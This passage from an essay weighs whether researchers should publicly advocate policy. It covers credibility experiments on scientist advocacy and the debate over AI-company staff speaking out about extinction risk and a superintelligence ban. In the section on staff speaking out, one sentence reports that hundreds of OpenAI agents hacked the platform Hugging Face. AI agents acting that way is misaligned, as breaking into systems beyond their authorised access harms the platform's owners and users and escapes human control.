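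Wilson lost credibility only when he recommended building nuclear plants, and the loss was slight, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. His recommendation to limit emissions from coal was equally specific and also rested on value judgements, so participants seem to have objected to the nuclear policy rather than to a scientist recommending a policy.

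The experiment tested advocacy under favorable conditions, though. Participants never saw the interview in which Wilson made his case, and they rated all six posts as more scientific than political. The researchers had made him a meteorologist because people tend to trust weather forecasters. He was also an older white man, and according to The Conversation, a woman or a nonwhite scientist might have had less freedom to speak out. Donner welcomed the findings in a commentary but warned scientists not to take them as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

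The sample was also too small to rule out a modest loss of trust. If the researchers split it evenly, about 200 people read each version. With groups of that size, a true loss of 0.15 standard deviations would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time. The experiment is still good evidence that trust doesn't collapse when a scientist makes a recommendation.

Beall and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Facebook experiment, also varied the topic. In late 2015 they showed 2,453 American adults an extract from a newspaper article by Dr. Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some participants read only about the dangers. Others also read a call for a law that few people would mind, such as tax rebates for solar panels, or for a more controversial one, such as limits on building near the coast. Participants rated Wilson's credibility from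 1 to 8, and the average was 5.77. The table shows how much each proposal changed his rating compared with describing the dangers alone. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Topic | Uncontroversial proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

Advocacy raised Wilson's credibility more often than it lowered it. His credibility clearly fell only when he advocated compulsory flu shots, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It rose when he advocated limits on coastal building, even though participants recognised this as the more controversial of the two weather proposals. The researchers suggest that this is because few people own land by the sea, whereas everyone would have had to get the flu shot. If they are right, calling for a ban on cages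 should do little harm to a hen researcher's credibility with the general public, who would just pay more for eggs, but much more harm with egg farmers.

The participants were not naive about what Wilson was doing. On all four topics, those who read a proposal were more likely to say that he wanted to persuade people to act. But this didn't count against him. On flu and climate change, people who saw him as trying to persuade actually rated him slightly higher. The impression that went with lower ratings on every topic was that he wanted to promote himself. (The researchers could not assign these impressions at random, so people who already disliked Wilson may simply have assumed worse motives.)

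### Marches and arrests

Some climate scientists have gone much further than writing newspaper articles and have blocked roads or occupied offices. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) tested the effect of this kind of activism. It is a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collected any data. In October 2024, the study had 2,856 Americans read a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling, which was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In one version only ordinary citizens took part, in another an environmental scientist called Dr. Alex Fraser endorsed the protest, and in a third Fraser joined it.

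The researchers measured their evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For trust in environmental scientists generally, "no effect" predicted the data 38 times better than "some effect". For trust in Fraser, it predicted the data less than twice as well, which is close to no evidence either way. If anything, people trusted Fraser slightly more for joining in.

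Fraser's involvement did not help the cause either. Support for expanding offshore drilling stayed the same, with a Bayes factor of 39 in favour of no effect. Participants could also promise part of a possible $100 prize to an environmental group, and they promised no more after reading about a scientist at the protest.

The experiment compares ratings of Fraser as a scientist who joins a protest with ratings of Fraser as one who endorses it. It cannot show whether Fraser would have been better off doing neither, because people who read about ordinary citizens had no Fraser in their story to rate. Many participants may also have paid little attention to Fraser. When asked for a short description of the story, only 29% of those who had read about Fraser mentioned a scientist.

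*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison. Each participant read about two environmental scientists, one of them an activist. In the first study, with 491 Americans, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave talks and interviews. Participants rated the activist's competence 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's 5.65, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. They also thought the activist slightly more hypocritical, but they agreed with both scientists' messages about equally.

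In the second study, which had 636 participants, the two scientists differed more starkly. Police had recently arrested the activist for trying to block a freight train, while the other scientist taught classes and organised lectures.

| Measure | Teacher | Arrested activist | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1–7) | 6.24 | 5.42 | 0.63 |
| Credibility of findings (0–10) | 8.15 | 6.71 | 0.54 |
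| Trust in the scientist's field (1–7) | 5.52 | 5.13 | 0.25 |
| Reader's intention to act (0–10) | 6.99 | 6.31 | 0.23 |

The arrest lowered the researcher's credibility and, to some extent, that of other people in the field. But the researcher still scored 6.71 out of 10, which is fairly good for someone arrested after trying to stop a train. The loss was smaller among participants who leaned left or already trusted science more. Even among self-described activists, the score fell from 8.88 to 8.10, but it fell more than twice as much among other participants, from 7.79 to 5.98.

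These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to, because the Facebook experiment would usually have missed a loss as small as 0.15 standard deviations. Thürmer and colleagues could detect it because each person rated both scientists, which removes differences in how generously people rate. But this design also draws attention to the contrast. Someone who reads about a lecturer and then about a scientist under arrest can guess what the researchers are interested in, whereas people reading a news story have no such comparison.

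The two scientists in the first study also differed in more than whether they went to rallies. The activist told readers that research and politics were closely aligned, while the other scientist claimed to speak as a neutral expert. Readers may therefore have rated the activist as less competent partly because of that statement, not only because of the rallies. A researcher who goes to the same rallies but keeps the two roles apart, as Weber wanted, might lose less credibility.

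The disagreement about trust in the field is harder to explain. Dablander and colleagues asked about environmental scientists in general. Thürmer and colleagues asked about scientists working on the activist's narrow subject, right after participants had read about the activist. One arrest could plausibly affect people's view of a small speciality they had just heard of more than their view of a whole profession. If so, effective altruists should worry about it more than climate scientists do, because few people have met more than one researcher who works on risks from advanced AI or on shrimp welfare.

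### When a party comes into it

Trust falls much further when a scientist sides with a political party. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023).

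Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 standard deviations lower for being well informed and 0.63 lower for being unbiased. Biden supporters rated it 0.11 higher for being well informed, and their rating of its impartiality barely changed. In a population split evenly between the two groups, the journal's average rating for being well informed would fall by about 0.37 standard deviations.

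Zhang also checked whether people acted on this distrust. While the Delta variant was spreading, participants could ask for articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of Covid. About 23% of Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement chose articles from *Nature*, compared with 37% of those who had read about the redesign. This seems to me the most worrying result in this literature, because the endorsement put people off information that might have protected them.

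Trust in scientists in general fell less, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations among Trump supporters. The journal lost trust, and its endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of how Biden or Trump would handle the pandemic. But the experiment measures the effect only on people who hear about the endorsement. Most Americans don't follow the editorials in scientific journals, and Zhang doesn't claim that the endorsement had this effect on the country as a whole.

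A protest can have a partisan effect without endorsing anybody. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey taken just before and after the 2017 March for Science, when scientists and their supporters rallied across the United States a few months after Trump took office. Liberals' opinions of scientists improved after the march, while conservatives' worsened.

Individual scientists reveal their politics more casually, on social media. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) found that 44% of almost 98,000 American academics on Twitter had taken a side on at least one of five contested topics between 2016 and 2022, compared with 7% of other American users. They then asked 1,704 Americans to rate invented scientists, each given a short biography and a real tweet suggesting that they were a strong or moderate Democrat, a strong or moderate Republican, or neutral. The table compares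 each partisan scientist's credibility with the neutral scientist's.

| Scientist's politics | All participants | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | about the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | about the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results. Neutral scientists did best overall, and stronger views cost more. But sharing the audience's politics earned scientists very little. Democrats trusted a Democratic scientist about as much as a neutral one, and Republicans trusted a strongly Republican scientist less than a neutral one. A scientist who talks only to allies therefore has almost nothing to gain from partisan signals, which supports Hanson's advice to leave them out. (The larger penalty for strong Republicans may partly reflect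 the particular tweets, which needn't have been equally provocative.)

Staying neutral doesn't fully protect a researcher's credibility either. In a further test, Alabrese and colleagues asked participants to judge economists who shared research on politically sensitive topics. Republicans found an economist less credible for sharing research that clashed with their politics. The penalty was larger if the economist also gave a left-leaning signal and smaller if the signal was right-leaning. Conservatives in the Facebook experiment likewise trusted Dr. Wilson less than other people did, whether or not he recommended anything. Some listeners infer a researcher's politics from the topic or the finding, however carefully the researcher words it.

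Studies disagree about how much the audience's politics matter when no party is mentioned, so avoiding parties may not protect a scientist's credibility with every audience. Beall and colleagues found that participants' ideology explained little about the effect of Wilson's proposals. Dablander and colleagues found strong evidence that the effect of Fraser's protest on trust in environmental scientists did not differ between Democrats and Republicans. Thürmer and colleagues, however, found bigger losses on the right, perhaps because a train blockade is enough of a political signal by itself.

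### Telling people what you value

Many effective altruists would prefer the looser norm of labelling value judgements, and philosophers who reject the value-free ideal often recommend something similar. Labelling them seems honest, but it might still reduce trust in the researcher.

*Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) reports two online experiments on how admitting to values affects a scientist's credibility. The results gave preliminary evidence that it can lower credibility, but the effect varied with whether readers shared the scientist's values, whether the conclusion went against those values, and whether the scientist was summarising evidence or recommending a policy.

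The second condition should interest advocacy groups. Beall and colleagues note the old finding that people trust speakers more when they seem to be arguing against their own interests. If the hen group openly supports the cage ban, readers have reason to discount its claim that hens in barns would dust-bathe more. But they have extra reason to believe its report that twice as many hens would be pecked to death, because a group that wanted to cheat would have left that out. An advocacy group that wants people to trust its research should therefore publish its inconvenient findings prominently.

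In a 2023 survey reported in *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*, 84% of Americans were at least somewhat confident that scientists give the public trustworthy information about their subject. But 70% said that scientists would not publish a finding that went against the interests of the organisation running the study.

Showing emotion appears to pose little risk to a researcher's credibility. In *Narratives of hope and concern*, van Eck and van der Meer (2025) gave 882 Americans a blog post in which a climate scientist was hopeful, frightened or neutral about the future, and either told a story about a heat wave that closed his children's school or stuck to the facts. Neither the emotion nor the story significantly reduced his credibility. A researcher who studies hens can probably admit that visiting a cage farm upset them.

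Phrasing a policy as a demand may do more harm. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, discuss evidence that scientists can gain trust by presenting policies as options instead of imperatives. Pielke's honest broker does roughly this, and the evidence is a reason to give conditional advice. "If you want the hens out by 2032, the ban is the best way" and "the evidence demands a ban" may rest on the same research, but the second also wrongly implies that legislators have no choice.

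### What scientists are afraid of

Messling and colleagues also report 2018 interviews with 47 climate scientists and communicators in the United States and Britain. Those who were wary of advocacy worried mainly that it would bias science, or make people suspect that it had, and that scientists would abuse their authority by speaking on subjects outside their expertise.

People who defended advocacy appealed to the same concerns. They thought that scientists protect the integrity of science when they correct somebody who misuses it, and that experts who see a danger have a duty to warn people. A single act can both defend the evidence and make a scientist look partisan, such as publicly contradicting a senator's claim about the climate.

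The interviewees' greatest fear about biased science was how their colleagues, rather than the public, would react. Other scientists judge whether their papers are sound, so a reputation for bias could end a career even if it never spread beyond the field. One interviewee said that a new scientist needs support, and worried about what happens "if you lose the support from your community". The experiments above measured only what members of the public thought of a scientist. A junior researcher could keep the public's trust and still lose the trust of the few people who decide on a grant.

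Scientists may be too pessimistic about the public's reaction. Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to predict the credibility penalty for political posts, and the scientists predicted a bigger penalty than the experiment had found. The scientists also thought it more acceptable to give opinions within one's own field than outside it, and believed that most academics agreed.

The public is divided over whether scientists should advocate. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% of Americans, but only 35% of Republicans, wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates. Worldwide, 54% supported advocacy by scientists and 20% opposed it. People can also want politicians to follow science while wanting scientists to keep out of politics. *An anchor in troubled times* reports surveys in Germany in which 81% of respondents in April 2020 thought political decisions about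 Covid should be based on science. The share who agreed that it is not up to scientists to get involved in politics also rose when the pandemic began.

### From strangers to officials

Effective altruists who give policy advice often want to convince a few dozen officials, not the general public, but none of these experiments used officials or legislators as the audience. The closest is a small test by Alabrese and colleagues with 135 journalists from several countries, who judge sources for a living. They rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The drops for Democratic scientists were 5% and 2%, which could be chance. Much of the sample was liberal, and conservative journalists were similarly biased against Democrats. Professional experience evidently didn't stop the journalists from reacting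 to a scientist's party, so it may not stop officials either.

The participants in these experiments knew an invented scientist for only a couple of minutes, and one striking fact matters a great deal when people know little else about someone. An official may have used the same adviser's work for years and checked some of it, which gives the official more to judge by.

A rough calculation suggests that public campaigning could hurt an unknown adviser's credibility more than that of an adviser with a good track record. Suppose an official thinks an unknown adviser is equally likely to be honest or to slant the facts, and that advisers who slant the facts are twice as likely to campaign in public. If the adviser campaigns, the official's confidence that the adviser is honest falls from 50% to 33%. Now suppose the official has already checked ten of the adviser's claims and found them all correct,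 and that an honest adviser's claims are correct 90% of the time and a slanted adviser's 70%. The official is then about 93% confident that the adviser is honest, and the same campaign lowers this only to 86%.

In this example, a single false claim would damage the adviser's credibility more than the campaign would, because slanted advisers make false claims three times as often as straight ones. The figures are invented, and an official who thought that only slanted advisers ever campaign would stop relying on any adviser who campaigned, whatever their record. The example suggests that new advisers have the most to gain from staying neutral, and that established ones can say what they think without losing much credibility as long as their factual claims keep proving correct.

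The loss of trust also depends on what the official already expects. Zhang asked participants beforehand how likely it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Among Trump supporters, the loss of trust was two to three times as large for those who thought it very unlikely as for those who were sure it had. A group whose views everyone knows should therefore lose less by stating them, and it also gains less by leaving them out of a report. A congressional aide who has read that the White House considers effective altruists opponents will not take a neutral paper from an effective altruist group at face value, and may wonder why the group doesn't say where it stands.

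However, an official may refuse to work with an adviser even if they trust the adviser's facts. A Republican legislator might believe every number in the hen group's report and still refuse to meet its authors, because a photograph with people who campaigned for Rivera would be hard to explain to voters. Advisers can lose access this way without losing credibility, and a survey about how competent or honest they seem would not measure that loss.

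The risk probably also depends on the subject. Climate change was already a partisan issue in the United States when these researchers studied it, and Dablander and colleagues found that participants' political party predicted their answers far better than anything the scientist did. Pesticide bans and lead paint have no such history, so advocacy on those subjects may be more like recommending storm alerts, which made Dr. Wilson more credible. Advocacy may also be less risky outside the United States. Dablander and colleagues cite a cross-country study in which activism raised scientists' credibility in some places and didn't lower it in any.

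## Whether researchers with strong views should state them publicly

Researchers who keep their opinions to themselves may protect their credibility and their access to officials, but their silence can mislead people. If someone has studied a danger for ten years and never says it worries them, most people will assume it doesn't.

### What a listener can infer from silence

Suppose 100 experts study a new technology and 60 of them are alarmed by it. Thirty of the alarmed experts say so in public, while the other 30 and all 40 of the calm experts stay silent. A listener who knows these figures should put the chance that a silent expert is alarmed at 30/70, or 43%.

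The chance that a silent expert is alarmed, 43%, is lower than the 60% for all experts, so silence is weak evidence of calm. People also keep quiet because of a contract, a nervous employer or a dislike of journalists. A listener who forgets this will put the chance below 43%, and one who assumes every silent expert is calm will think only 30 of the 100 are alarmed, instead of 60.

If a share a of all experts are alarmed, and a share s of those speak up, the chance that a silent expert is alarmed is

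a(1 − s)/(1 − as).

With a at 60%, the chance that a silent expert is alarmed is 57% if a tenth of the alarmed experts speak and 13% if nine tenths do. Silence is therefore weak evidence of an expert's views in a field where hardly anyone speaks, and becomes much stronger evidence as more alarmed experts speak. An awkward side effect of any campaign to make experts speak up is that alarmed experts who still have a good reason to keep quiet will look calmer than before.

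The result also depends on how many calm experts speak. If half of them spoke too, 30 alarmed and 20 calm experts would be silent. A listener could then infer nothing from an expert's silence, since 60% of the silent experts would be alarmed, the same share as in the whole field. In a company that sells the technology, calm staff probably find it easier to speak than alarmed staff. If three quarters of the calm experts spoke, the public would hear from 30 experts on each side and think the field was evenly divided, even though 30 of the 40 silent experts would be alarmed.

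An expert can correct these mistakes without recommending anything. "I think there is a 20% chance that this kills everyone" is a forecast, and a value-neutral report could include it. So the argument from silence counts more clearly against withholding forecasts than against withholding recommendations.

### Asking AI company staff to speak

In September 2025, Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau said that many people who had joined AI companies hoping to make them safer privately think the race to superintelligence is unacceptably likely to end in disaster and would prefer a ban. They asked these people to say so publicly, and wanted influential staff to press their companies to let colleagues speak without retaliation. They asked everyone else to praise people who join a company and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical about the motives of those who join and stay silent.

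They did not ask anyone to resign. They compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which the United States kept building warheads but also made clear that it would prefer an agreement. Engineers can likewise say that every company should stop, and that they will try to make their own company's models less dangerous until then. An agreement to stop is only likely if its supporters know how many others would back it, which they can't know if everyone keeps quiet.

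Several employees responded to the request. One, who works on making Anthropic's models more capable, wrote with about 70% confidence that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement, and added that voicing such views inside the company had not harmed them socially. But some of the staff who had been silent were not alarmed. An OpenAI employee opposed a pause and wrote that the odds of a superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were tiny.

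The most sustained resistance came from a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who thought a ban had no realistic chance of passing and that publicly calling for one would either go unnoticed or annoy the people inside the company whom safety staff need to influence. The researcher's main worry was that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and listen to them less when an important decision came up. Being fired was less of a concern, because firing someone for this would create a martyr. Someone who condemned the race on a podcast would probably not get permission to do another.

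Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that officials doubt the danger partly because people at the companies never say they would rather everyone stopped. He thought even 12 respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. The DeepMind researcher expected at most 50 or so employees, out of thousands, to speak up, and doubted they would add much to warnings from people like the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Soares argued that if a company forbids even a passing remark that the race is crazy, it is using its safety researchers to look responsible, and those researchers should consider leaving.

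The DeepMind researcher also said audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind, but admitted that people who watched a recent interview might draw some wrong conclusions. Relying on audiences to make that assumption seems to be the weakest part of the case for discretion. Colleagues in the industry may know how to allow for a company's limits on what its employees say, but a voter who comes across a cheerful interview about safety research won't know what the speaker left out.

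Another participant suggested a compromise in which experts would say that the risk is catastrophic without recommending a pause. A defender of the original request answered that a warning alone is ambiguous. It could mean "stop", "give my team more money" or "help us beat our careless rivals", and some politicians do ask whether the experts who warn them support stopping. That is a good reason to go beyond a forecast, because what experts recommend is evidence of how seriously they take their own numbers. Experts could convey much of the same information through conditional advice, such as "If you want the risk of extinction below 1%, you will have to stop companies from building this."

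Treating silent people with suspicion can also make public statements less reliable as evidence. One critic called it a threat, which Bagiński and Buteau denied, saying that they wanted nobody to profess a view they didn't hold. But social pressure can have this effect whatever the people applying it intend. Suppose all 60 alarmed experts speak, and half of the 40 calm ones claim to be alarmed to keep their friends' respect. The public will then hear 80 declarations of alarm, a quarter of them insincere.

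A year later, something like what Soares had hoped for happened at Anthropic. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit and accused AI companies of recklessly rushing to build models that could threaten human survival (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). People had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff still at the company publicly endorsed the warning, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Benton had left two weeks earlier with a vague plan to write about it at some point, and Coxon's resignation made Benton want to say more straight away (*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026).

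This is what you would expect if each public statement makes the next one easier. But the staff also had more to be alarmed about than in 2025. Benton mentions the hundreds of OpenAI agents that had recently hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and some people might have spoken up after that even if Coxon had stayed. The episode also doesn't show whether the staff lost influence by speaking out, since outsiders can't see whether they are now left out of meetings.

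### Whether courage works

Soares had made a broader case a few months before that exchange, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argues that listeners pick up on shame. They will treat a belief in extinction risk as embarrassing if you seem embarrassed by it, and are more likely to take the threat seriously if you speak of it as obvious and serious.

He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians produce nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had assumed the official wasn't alarmed because they had heard no alarm, which is the same mistake people make when experts stay silent.

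A single dinner is weak evidence, and Soares's political example is harder to interpret. Friends of his helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law, but Soares concluded that politicians had never understood the bill as a response to a deadly threat, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He cites Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who described regulation as helping China or the established tech companies.

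Soares concedes that each of them could interpret the evidence to fit what they already thought. His examples are also less relevant than they look, since neither Cruz nor Vance had a vote on a Californian bill. The governor stopped the bill, and a version with more language about extinction would still have needed his signature.

His other evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is impressive for a book with that title. But most elected officials declined to comment, and at the time of writing, none of the members of Congress who had praised it privately would do so in public. Praising a book is also much easier than voting for a law.

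*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives evidence on the other side. The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that the share concerned about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, although campaigners were talking about extinction more. The survey can't show that the warnings caused the fall, and concern might have dropped further without them. But it is a reason not to assume that the public will respond to plain speech as Soares's readers did. The same post credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading over a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, so talk of extinction may work better in meetings with politicians than in advertisements.

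Soares uses "courage" to mean saying what you believe, and he accepts that arrogance puts people off. One reader added that it is usually a mistake to act as if a belief is obvious when it isn't obvious to your audience. A researcher can say without embarrassment that they put the risk of extinction at 20%, and still explain patiently where that number comes from.

### People who agreed but would not sign

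Bagiński and Buteau later circulated a short statement supporting a ban on superintelligence. They sent it to people who had done technical AI safety research, mostly outside the big companies. Some agreed with it but declined to sign, and the organisers published their reasons with replies.

| Reason for not signing | Organisers' reply |
|---|---|
| I would word it differently | So would everyone, and you can publish your own version as well |
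| I already speak publicly | Many people will remember one shared sentence but never read your posts |
| It has no way to lift the ban | A scientific consensus and public support could lift it, as with other bans |
| Policy is different from stating facts | Policymakers say they need clear signals from experts before hard decisions |
| I don't want to be exposed | Promise to sign once enough others have |
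| We should save our political capital for a crisis | A crisis is only useful to people who have prepared opinion beforehand |

The promise to sign once others do is a clever way to overcome silence, because it lets people find out how many agree with them before anyone takes a risk. The organisers also fully accept one reason for not signing, which is that the statement doesn't capture a person's views. Several of the other reasons are versions of this one, so the organisers concede more than they seem to. For example, a researcher who wants a ban only as part of an international treaty would mislead readers by signing a sentence that leaves out the treaty.

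One commenter thought the organisers should have asked researchers what they would be willing to sign before writing anything, and believed the Center for AI Safety had drafted its May 2023 statement this way. That one-sentence statement called only for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it. Buteau still found it extremely useful in conversation two years later. But vaguer wording attracts more signatures while telling readers less about what each signatory supports. A policymaker had pointed out to Buteau that readers couldn't tell from the statement whether the signatories wanted international cooperation or just more funding.

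One reason to worry about political capital is that a badly timed statement can harm people who had no part in it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz declined to sign it but was glad it existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he says he was wrong to be glad, because opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause in 2023.

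The institute tried again with a statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

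This text does say when the ban would end, but the AI policy writer Dean Ball objected to that condition. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built, but could not see how research would continue in practice under "until proven safe". He also thought that enforcing a real ban would take a global body with alarming powers. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement. Tegmark is right that people can state a goal before they have a plan, but Ball's objection shows why some experts who fear superintelligence might honestly refuse to sign if they also fear how a ban would probably be enforced.

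### Speaking only about your subject

Some campaigners want experts to speak out forcefully about AI and keep quiet about nearly everything else. One, a former physicist who campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, argues that audiences follow influencers for who they are but listen to professionals for what they know. In the campaigner's view, professionals who take sides in an unrelated controversy will alienate half the audience and give opponents something to use against them, while changing hardly anyone's mind. The campaigner's example is an interview in which Hinton told Senator Bernie Sanders that a persuasive speaker could get a crowd to invade the Capitol without going there in person. Sanders very likely agreed, but he paused, said "okay" and changed the subject.

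*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* makes a similar argument about an imaginary astronomer, who has calculated that an asteroid is as likely as not to strike the Earth in 2035. The astronomer testifies before Congress and raises money to deflect it, but also tweets about zoning reform, which makes people wonder how real the threat is. According to the post, people working on AI safety have to engage in politics because they ask governments for treaties and limits on computing power, but they should engage only in the politics that their central aims require.

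This advice fits the trust experiments fairly well, since partisan signals reduced scientists' credibility much more than most recommendations did. The post's own evidence is weaker. It blames climate activists for commenting on every other cause, but it also says that the affected industries spent decades and billions making climate change look like a left-wing concern, which greater discipline among activists might not have stopped. One reader pointed to the software activist Richard Stallman, who posts about climate change almost daily, along with many other topics. The reader had never doubted that Stallman was serious about the climate.

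It can be hard to say where an expert's subject ends. During the Covid pandemic, some doctors said that people could break the rules on gatherings to protest for social justice, and many listeners heard politics in what should have been medical advice. One commenter suggested that such a doctor could instead have said that all gatherings spread disease, though outdoor ones spread it less, and that governments should cancel them by default, but that this cause was worth the risk. A listener could then accept the medical claim and reject the judgement about the cause. If the doctor had made only the medical claim, listeners would probably have guessed the doctor's view of the cause anyway.

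The asteroid argument also fits a movement with one aim better than effective altruism, whose members work on pesticides, hen welfare and housing as well as AI. Comparing causes is part of their work, though an AI adviser can still leave zoning to colleagues who study it.

### When listeners already know your side

Presenting as neutral helps an adviser less when their allegiances are easy to look up. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that experts on AI risk succeeded in 2023 because politicians such as Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, knew little about AI and wanted someone to explain it. By early 2025 politicians thought they understood it, and they could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

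A reader of Leicht's post saw a precedent in the American debate over banning nuclear tests in the 1950s. The historical study they quoted found that scientists who favoured a ban relied on their expertise, but equally qualified scientists, such as Edward Teller, disputed whether a ban was feasible or useful. Their disagreement weakened both the test ban and the public's image of scientists as objective. The treaty of 1963 still allowed tests underground. Alarmed AI researchers face the same difficulty, because other well-known researchers will contradict them. But staying silent wouldn't have helped the scientists who wanted a ban, because Congress would then have heard mainly from Teller.

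Leicht doesn't conclude that researchers should campaign for whatever they believe. After Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres, he argued in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. A pause would need votes from groups that worry about jobs, electricity or big tech companies, and those groups are stronger than the ones that worry about extinction. They would want a victory before the next election, so Congress would pass a domestic pause and leave a treaty for later. Computing power, money and talent would then move to other countries, some less democratic.

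A small calculation shows how someone who wants a pause could accept this. Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of producing a pause backed by a treaty, which would do 10 units of good, and a 15% chance of producing a pause in one country, which would do 4 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.5 − 0.6, or −0.1. (These numbers are invented, and doubling the chance of the treaty would make the campaign clearly worthwhile.)

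*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that Leicht treats a pause as drawing a new future at random from a fixed set, which would make it a bad bet when the present is better than average. The objection seems fair, because people would use a pause to learn how to make AI safer, which should improve the odds. But it doesn't address his forecast about what Congress would pass.

### Not deceiving, answering and campaigning

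A researcher who favours a ban might have three duties to the public: not to deceive people about that opinion, to give it when asked, and to campaign for it. The arguments for speaking out don't support all three equally.

The argument from silence mainly supports the duty not to deceive. It applies most strongly to someone who knows that an audience will draw a false conclusion and goes ahead anyway, as with the cheerful interview, and hardly at all to a junior engineer whose opinion nobody has wondered about. A researcher can meet this duty without revealing their views, by saying "I don't comment in public on whether companies should be building this." If calm and alarmed experts were equally ready to say that, a listener would have no reason to move from 60%. Epoch AI, a research group that has decided not to discuss risk, can likewise avoid misleading people who know about its rule.

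Soares's dinner and the politicians' question about stopping both support the view that researchers have a duty to answer when asked. An official who asks an adviser "Would you stop this if you could?" wants to know, so an honest reply puts the adviser's access at less risk than an unprompted speech would. The answer can also include conditions that don't fit in a one-sentence statement, such as "yes with a treaty, no without one". The duty has limits. An AI researcher can decline to discuss immigration, and an employee can tell a journalist that company rules forbid a reply.

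A duty to campaign is much harder to justify, because the researcher has to be confident that the policy is good, that a campaign would produce that policy instead of a worse one, and that campaigning is a better use of their time than research. Leicht's objections and the fear of losing influence are relevant to these points, but neither is a good reason to give an official a false impression.

Campaigning can also make it harder to stay honest. In Hardin's press release for the 2025 statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Tegmark says that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5% supported the current, unregulated path and 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe, so the 95% may include people with no opinion. A researcher who signed the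 statement did not sign that claim, but a sceptical official may hold it against them.

The experts who spoke out in the autumn of 2026 did different things. Benton warned that AI agents smarter than any living human might exist within a couple of years, and that humanity might not survive the transition. That is a forecast, even if Benton hoped it would alarm people. In September, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio described the danger to the UN Security Council (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He and Hinton then engaged in issue advocacy by joining 400 scientists who called for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

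Bengio (2026) also makes a more personal appeal in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He tells researchers at the leading companies that he spent years minimising his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to continue the work he loved. His experience suggests that an expert's sincere lack of concern can be poor evidence of safety.

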